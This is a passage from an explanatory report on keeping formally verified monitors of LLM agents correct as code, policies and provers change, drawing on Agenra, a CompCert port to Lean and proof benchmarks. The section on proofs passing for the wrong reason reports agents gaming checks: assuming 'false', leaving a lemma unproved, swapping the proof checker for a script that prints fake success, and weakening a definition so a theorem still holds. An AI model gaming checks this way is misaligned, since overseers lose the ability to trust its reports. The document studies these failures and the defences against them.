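Trace validation and differential testing can reveal that the shop's code and its formal model no longer match. The shop then has to change one or both without losing its guarantee. How much work this takes depends on the change:

| Change | What still holds | What the shop has to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new permission | Theorems about every policy | Theorems about the old policy, and whether the agent can still do its work |
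| A new tool | Theorems about the monitor's own code | Whether all the tool's effects reach the monitor under a correct description |
| A rewritten function | Theorems that don't depend on the function | Every theorem that does |
| A new version of the prover | The truth of each theorem | Whether the proofs still compile, and how the compiled program behaves |

Lean may not flag a new tool that the policy should cover. Suppose the shop adds `issue_credit`, which pays customers in store credit. If the developer adds it to the type `Call` in the Lean proof of R2, Lean rejects `step` and its proof until she defines how the monitor treats the new call. But if the parser turns the call into `other`, everything still compiles. The theorem `r2` remains true, but Ana can get both her money and a credit for the same order. A wrong description of a tool has a similar effect. In a test in *Agenra*,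 the monitor let a tool delete more than its declaration listed.

A new version of Lean can rename a lemma or change what `simp` does, so a correct proof may stop compiling. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, users converted the library Mathlib with a semi-automatic translator and then repaired much of it by hand. Staying on an old version is also risky, because it keeps any kernel or compiler faults that the developers have since fixed.

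### When a wider permission blocks legitimate work

*Agenra* shows that a change that only widens a permission can break an agent's workflow when calls use permissions up, even though the policy still covers every call it covered before. In its policies, each permission names an action, the things it applies to and a quota. The monitor checks the permissions in order and deducts from the first one that matches the call and has quota left. It doesn't restore the quota if the tool then fails, because the effects of a failed call may be unknown.

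Suppose a task may delete file A once and file B once, and the policy lists the permission for B first. Someone then widens that permission to cover either file:

| Calls | Before: "B once", "A once" | After: "A or B once", "A once" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | both allowed | both allowed |
| Delete A, then B | both allowed | **B blocked** |
| Delete A, then A again | second call blocked | **both allowed** |

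After the change, deleting A uses up the wider permission and leaves no permission to delete B. Deleting A twice now works, because each deletion uses a different permission. The change blocks a legitimate pair of deletions and allows a forbidden one. Checking each call separately would not reveal either problem, nor would a test run that happens to delete B first.

A cleverer monitor could save the wider permission for B, but no monitor can always choose correctly without knowing the agent's later calls. Suppose one permission covers deleting A or B, another covers deleting A or C, and the agent starts by deleting A. Charging the first permission rules out a later deletion of B, and charging the second rules out a later deletion of C. The researchers, who credit this result to Barth and Mitchell's 2006 work on digital media licences, keep the simple charging rule and check each revision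 of the policy instead.

### Matching the old ledger with the new one

A revision preserves workflows if the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed, provided that the outside services return the same results. There are usually too many sequences to try one by one. Agenra instead looks for a simulation between the two ledgers, where a ledger is a list of permissions with a count of how often calls have used each one. Let u be the counts in the old ledger and u′ those in the new one. A simulation is a relation R that meets two conditions:

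- Start: R relates the initial counts of the two ledgers.
- Step: if R relates u to u′, and the old ledger can charge a call and move from u to v, then the new ledger can charge the same call and move from u′ to some v′ such that R relates v to v′.

By induction, the new policy then allows every finite sequence that the old one allowed. This is forward simulation, with the old policy as the implementation and the new policy as the formal model.

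No simulation exists for the two files. Both ledgers start at (0, 0). Deleting A uses the second permission in the old ledger, which moves it to (0, 1), and the first permission in the new ledger, which moves it to (1, 0). A simulation R would therefore have to relate (0, 1) to (1, 0). The old ledger can then charge a deletion of B, but the new one can't, because its first permission is exhausted and its second covers only A.

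Some changes always have a simulation, including raising a quota, adding a permission at the end, and swapping two neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. For a higher quota, R holds when every permission has at least as much quota left in the new ledger as in the old one. Suppose the old ledger charges permission j. The new ledger charges either j or an earlier matching permission k that still has quota. If it charges j, R still holds because both ledgers lose one unit there. If it charges k, the old ledger must have had none left at k, or it would have charged k itself. The new ledger has zero or more left at k after the charge, so R still holds.

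For changes outside these patterns, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks the two conditions. A bad proposal can't produce a false certificate, but the search may fail to find a relation even if the revision is harmless. Call arguments can take unlimited values, and some permissions refer to an address the agent looks up only during the task. The researchers therefore prove in Lean that a finite table of cases covers all the possibilities.

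### Preserving workflows is not the same as preventing harm

Suppose someone adds a second "A once" to the end of the original list instead of widening the permission for B. Every old sequence still works, because the monitor uses up the same permissions as before, but the agent can now delete A twice. In the shop, a second permission to refund order 1042 would preserve every workflow but break R2. Removing the only permission to pay refunds would keep R2 but stop the agent from paying any refunds. The shop therefore needs one check that its workflows still work and another that the new policy still blocks what the shop's rules forbid.

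For the second check, Agenra can search all sequences of calls up to a chosen length. In one example, an agent emails a report. Raising the sending quota from one to two kept every workflow, but the search found a sequence that sends the report twice. The search slows quickly as the maximum length increases. With a quota of one, it visited about 67,000 states for sequences of up to six events and 12.3 million for up to eight. The 12.3 million-state search took over two and a half minutes.

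The Lean proofs cover the monitor functions that match a call with a permission, charge the permission, record looked-up addresses, use up one-time approvals and check which tool produced an argument. The theorem about revisions also covers the rest of each call's path through the Lean core, even when the call fails. It does not cover the Python code, the tools' behaviour or parts of the decoding.

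The theorem also assumes a new task and one call at a time, so it doesn't cover a conversation already under way when the policy changes. Each quota applies to only one task, so the quotas can't enforce R2 across Ana's two chats.

To test the method, the researchers wrote 51 revisions, including all 24 orders of a four-permission policy. A separate program explored every possible sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all workflows and 30 did not. The Lean checks certified all 21, 16 through the standard patterns and five through a proposed relation, and none of the 30. The theorem already rules out certificates for harmful revisions, so a certificate for any of the 30 would have revealed a bug in the program. The certification of all 21 harmless revisions is more informative, but the researchers wrote the small policies themselves and caution that the result doesn't represent real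 maintenance.

Lean also certified one real change, in which the developers of the app builder Dyad raised a message quota from five to ten. However, Dyad returns quota after a failed message and resets it after a period of time, and the formal model includes neither behavior.

Experiments with live LLMs don't show that Agenra blocks more attacks than simpler code. Without a guard, the LLM Qwen sent the confidential report in 15 of 20 attacked runs. Both Agenra and a guard that the researchers wrote by hand reduced this to zero. Qwen completed only five of the 20 tasks in each case. The advantage of a declared policy is that software can compare one version with the next.

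### Why a correct rewrite breaks a proof

Code changes are harder to check automatically, because a proof depends on how a function is written as well as on what it computes. In the proof of R2, `run` calls itself on the older outputs and then applies `step` to the newest one. A developer who worries about long conversations might replace it with a loop that starts from the oldest output:

```lean
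def run (parse : String → Call) (outputs : List String) : List Nat :=
  outputs.foldl (fun paid out => step paid (parse out)) []
```

This function returns the same log when given the same outputs in the opposite order, and `r2` is still true. But the proof of `r2` fails because the induction hypothesis now concerns a run that starts with an empty log, while the rest of the loop starts with whatever the first output left there. The developer has to prove a stronger lemma, that *any* log without duplicates still has none after the loop, and derive `r2` from it.

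Such failures spread when many proofs share a definition. Wang and colleagues give an example from their work on CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code allows. The original proof defines membership in a list by two rules, one for the first element and one for the rest. An LLM agent replaced them with the statement that some element of the list equals the one in question. The definitions are logically equivalent, but later proofs could no longer use the two rules or the induction that follows from them.

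### Moving a verified compiler from Rocq to Lean

Wang and colleagues ported CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean, which amounts to replacing the prover and all its libraries at once. The core now has 149,038 lines of Rocq, and one expert directing parallel LLM agents ported it in about six weeks. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years to write.

The agents worked on 166 units. They first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most proofs for later. Other agents then compared the result with the Rocq source. The first comparison found that 1,091 statements had become `True`, which is trivial to prove. The project had appeared to build successfully only because the build didn't include the translated files. After eleven broad rounds of review and repair, followed by reviews of the list of statements, the expert froze the definitions and statements.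 The agents then began most of the proofs.

Of 4,908 required proofs, 170 already existed. Agents finished another 4,267 automatically, and the expert guided further sessions on the remaining 471. In these sessions, agents found that a theorem about floating-point numbers lacked two assumptions. They proved this with a counterexample that Lean checked, then repaired the statement. An audit of 75,348 declarations found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

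The expert sent 1,071 messages, of which Wang and colleagues classify only three as technical direction. The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens on the port, about 59% of them to review and repair definitions and statements. There is no proof that the Lean and Rocq versions mean the same thing, but Wang and colleagues compared the compilers on more than 18,000 programs and found identical intermediate code at all nine stages they checked. This is strong evidence about the compiler, but the tests don't cover the Lean description of what C programs mean, on which the main theorem depends. Only the reviews cover that description, and in the last review 25 units had no accepted result. The expert waived two planned checks and went ahead.

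In a further experiment, closer to ordinary maintenance, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the compiled programs faster without breaking the correctness theorem. In Lean, it added three new optimisations with their proofs, and the test programs ran 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert. In Rocq, it added no new optimisations, and the speedup was 2.3%. The Lean compiler took about twice as long as the original to compile programs, both before and after the changes. There was only one attempt in each prover, so the experiment can't show that Lean caused the difference, but it does show that an agent can extend a large verified program and its proof together.

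### How often agents finish a proof

Three other studies from 2026 measure how often agents succeed when people don't guide them. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, have agents complete Lean repositories in which the types, function signatures and specifications are fixed. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, translate TLA+ specifications into the language of the deductive verifier Verus and have an agent prove one temporal property at a time. In *TLAPS-Bench*, agents prove properties of real systems directly in TLA+:

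| Study | What the agent writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | All functions and proofs in a repository | 27 of 43 repositories complete |
| Strelbytska and colleagues, translation by a fixed program | A proof of one property | 3,094 of 5,160 |
| Strelbytska and colleagues, translation by an LLM | A proof of one property | 492 of a sample of 500 |
| *TLAPS-Bench* | Invariants and a proof of one property | 31 of 70 |

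The percentages aren't comparable. Strelbytska and colleagues drew their sample of 500 from properties that their agent had already proved in the other translation, so the 98% is little evidence of how it would do on new properties. *TLAPS-Bench* instead retires properties that agents find easy. *Vero* has 2,705 specifications in total and counts a repository only if the agent proves every specification in it.

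Liveness properties such as R3 remain harder than safety properties. Strelbytska and colleagues gave eleven LLMs the same 40 tasks, ten for each of three safety types and ten for liveness. On the tasks that the fixed program had translated, the LLMs together succeeded in 73 to 76 of 110 attempts for each safety type and 58 of 110 for liveness. The liveness tasks were about as long as the others, so length doesn't explain the gap. The two strongest LLMs solved all 40 tasks.

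Success depends heavily on finding a good invariant. Two of the properties in *TLAPS-Bench* concern how ZooKeeper's servers choose a leader. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs about messages and transactions, ran out of its token budget and proved neither property. GPT-6 Astra proved both by treating every recorded vote and every acknowledgement in transit to a server as a claim of support for a leader. In most failed attempts, the agent never found a strong enough invariant or never connected its lemmas to the goal. In 537 attempts, the agent handed the whole theorem to an automatic solver without dividing it into smaller steps.

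When agents may also write the code, they can choose an implementation that is easy to verify. Ye and colleagues found that agents sometimes avoided a difficult algorithm by writing a simpler one that met the same specifications. The shop might welcome a simpler monitor, but it may be slower, and R1 to R3 don't cover speed. On harder repositories, agents rewrote functions and broke proofs in other files.

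These three studies start without proofs. The shop is more likely to start with a verified monitor that needs a small change, and the compiler experiment is the only evidence for that case.

### Proofs that pass for the wrong reason

An agent told to make a proof pass can change what it has to prove. *TLAPS-Bench* describes three such attempts from real runs. One agent added an assumption equivalent to "false", from which every theorem follows. Another relied on a lemma whose proof it had left out. A third replaced the proof checker with a short script that printed "All 214 obligations proved."

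Some changes leave the theorem's text untouched. Suppose the shop starts to allow partial refunds, and an agent changes the log in the proof of R2 from a list of orders to a list of pairs, each with an order and an amount. It changes `step` to match:

```lean
  | .pay o amount =>
      if (o, amount) ∈ paid then paid else (o, amount) :: paid
```

The statement of `r2` is unchanged, and almost the same proof works. But "no duplicates" now means only that nobody gets the *same amount* twice for the same order. Ana can get 95 dollars back for a 95-dollar order, and then another 94. The agent may not have intended to cheat, just as nobody intended the 1,091 empty statements in the compiler port.

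The studies use four kinds of protection, each of which misses something that another can detect:

- Frozen statements. In *TLAPS-Bench*, the specification and the properties are read-only, and a fresh container with the original tools checks the finished proof. Ye and colleagues copy only the regions that the agent may edit into a clean repository. In the refund example, the shop would have to freeze the type of the log and the definition of `step` along with the theorem, or state R2 about a separate list of payments that the agent can't redefine.
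- Axiom audits. A program lists every assumption that a proof depends on, including those behind each lemma it uses. This catches the assumption of "false" but not a statement that has become `True`, which needs no assumptions. It can also miss a difference between the definition in a proof and the code that runs. Lean has an attribute, `implemented_by`, that substitutes other code when the program is compiled, and Ye and colleagues screen for its misuse with fixed rules and an LLM judge.
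- Independent comparison. The compiler port had its Rocq source to compare with. The shop has no second version, but it can rerun its example traces and mutants after every change. A trace with two refunds of different amounts for one order would expose the faulty log.
- Separate review. Strelbytska and colleagues use one LLM to write proofs and another, with no memory of the work, to review them. A set of scripts that they call the gatekeeper runs under its own user account and is the only program that can merge a proof. It does so only if the automatic checks and the reviewer have both accepted the proof.

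A frozen statement may be wrong, so an agent that cannot change it needs a way to report the fault. In *TLAPS-Bench*, the agent can submit a counterexample instead of a proof. While preparing the benchmark, the researchers found 46 faults in the specifications. One let a MongoDB transaction read data from two different points in time. Earlier model checking had missed this fault because it covered only a single router. Ye and colleagues accept a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the supplied code violates it, and then have a person correct the fault.

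A failed search for a proof doesn't show that a property is false. Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline can't reliably distinguish a false property from one that is too hard to prove. In one run, the LLM writing the proof labeled a property false, the reviewer rejected that label, and the first LLM then proved the property.

This suggests that the shop should let agents rewrite the monitor and its proofs freely, as long as the checks pass. Only the refunds manager and the developer should be able to change R1, R2, R3, the rule about accounts, or the definitions these depend on. When the shop introduces partial refunds, the manager will have to decide whether R2 should limit the number of refunds or their total, because a proof can't settle that question.

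### Checking regenerated code while it runs

If an LLM rewrites the harness every week, the shop may prefer to leave the harness unproved and check its effects at run time. CompCert does this for register allocation, which decides which values the processor keeps in its fastest storage. The allocation algorithm is unproved, but a small verified program checks each result, and the compiler stops with an error if the check fails. Wang and colleagues could therefore use a new, unproved allocator in their port without weakening the main theorem, which covers only successful compilations.

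For R2, a small verified checker would hold the formal model's state, which is the set of refunded orders. When the harness requests a payment, the checker looks for a step with the same effect that the formal model allows from the current state. If it finds one, it updates the set and sends the payment. Otherwise, it blocks the request. A refinement proof establishes this match in advance for every possible step, whereas the checker establishes it only for the next step. Trace validation makes a similar comparison, but usually after the payment has been made. If an LLM added the faulty retry loop to `pay_refund`, the checker would block the second request to the payment provider.

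In *Agenra*, checking a workflow of three to five calls took a median of 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds with the Lean core and 0.8 to 1.5 milliseconds with a Python version, far less than an LLM needs to write a reply.

The larger drawback is that faults appear while customers are waiting. If a new version of the harness sends the wrong order number, the checker may block a legitimate refund, and Ana has to wait for an employee. A failed proof would have stopped that version before release. The shop can reduce this risk by testing each version with simulated conversations and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

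The checker also can't rely on anything the regenerated code controls. It needs its own record of refunds, because a new harness might change what the "refunded" status in the database means. Like any monitor, it also has to check and record a refund in one step and be the only program with the payment key. It can't make the harness answer a customer or prevent the harness's replies from revealing another customer's orders.

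Run-time checks work best when a result is easier to check than to produce. For R2, the checker only has to look up an order in a set. But if the harness calculated partial refunds from discounts, shipping costs and returned items, the checker would have to repeat the calculation to know whether the amount was right. The shop would then have a second implementation to specify, prove and update whenever its pricing or discount rules changed.
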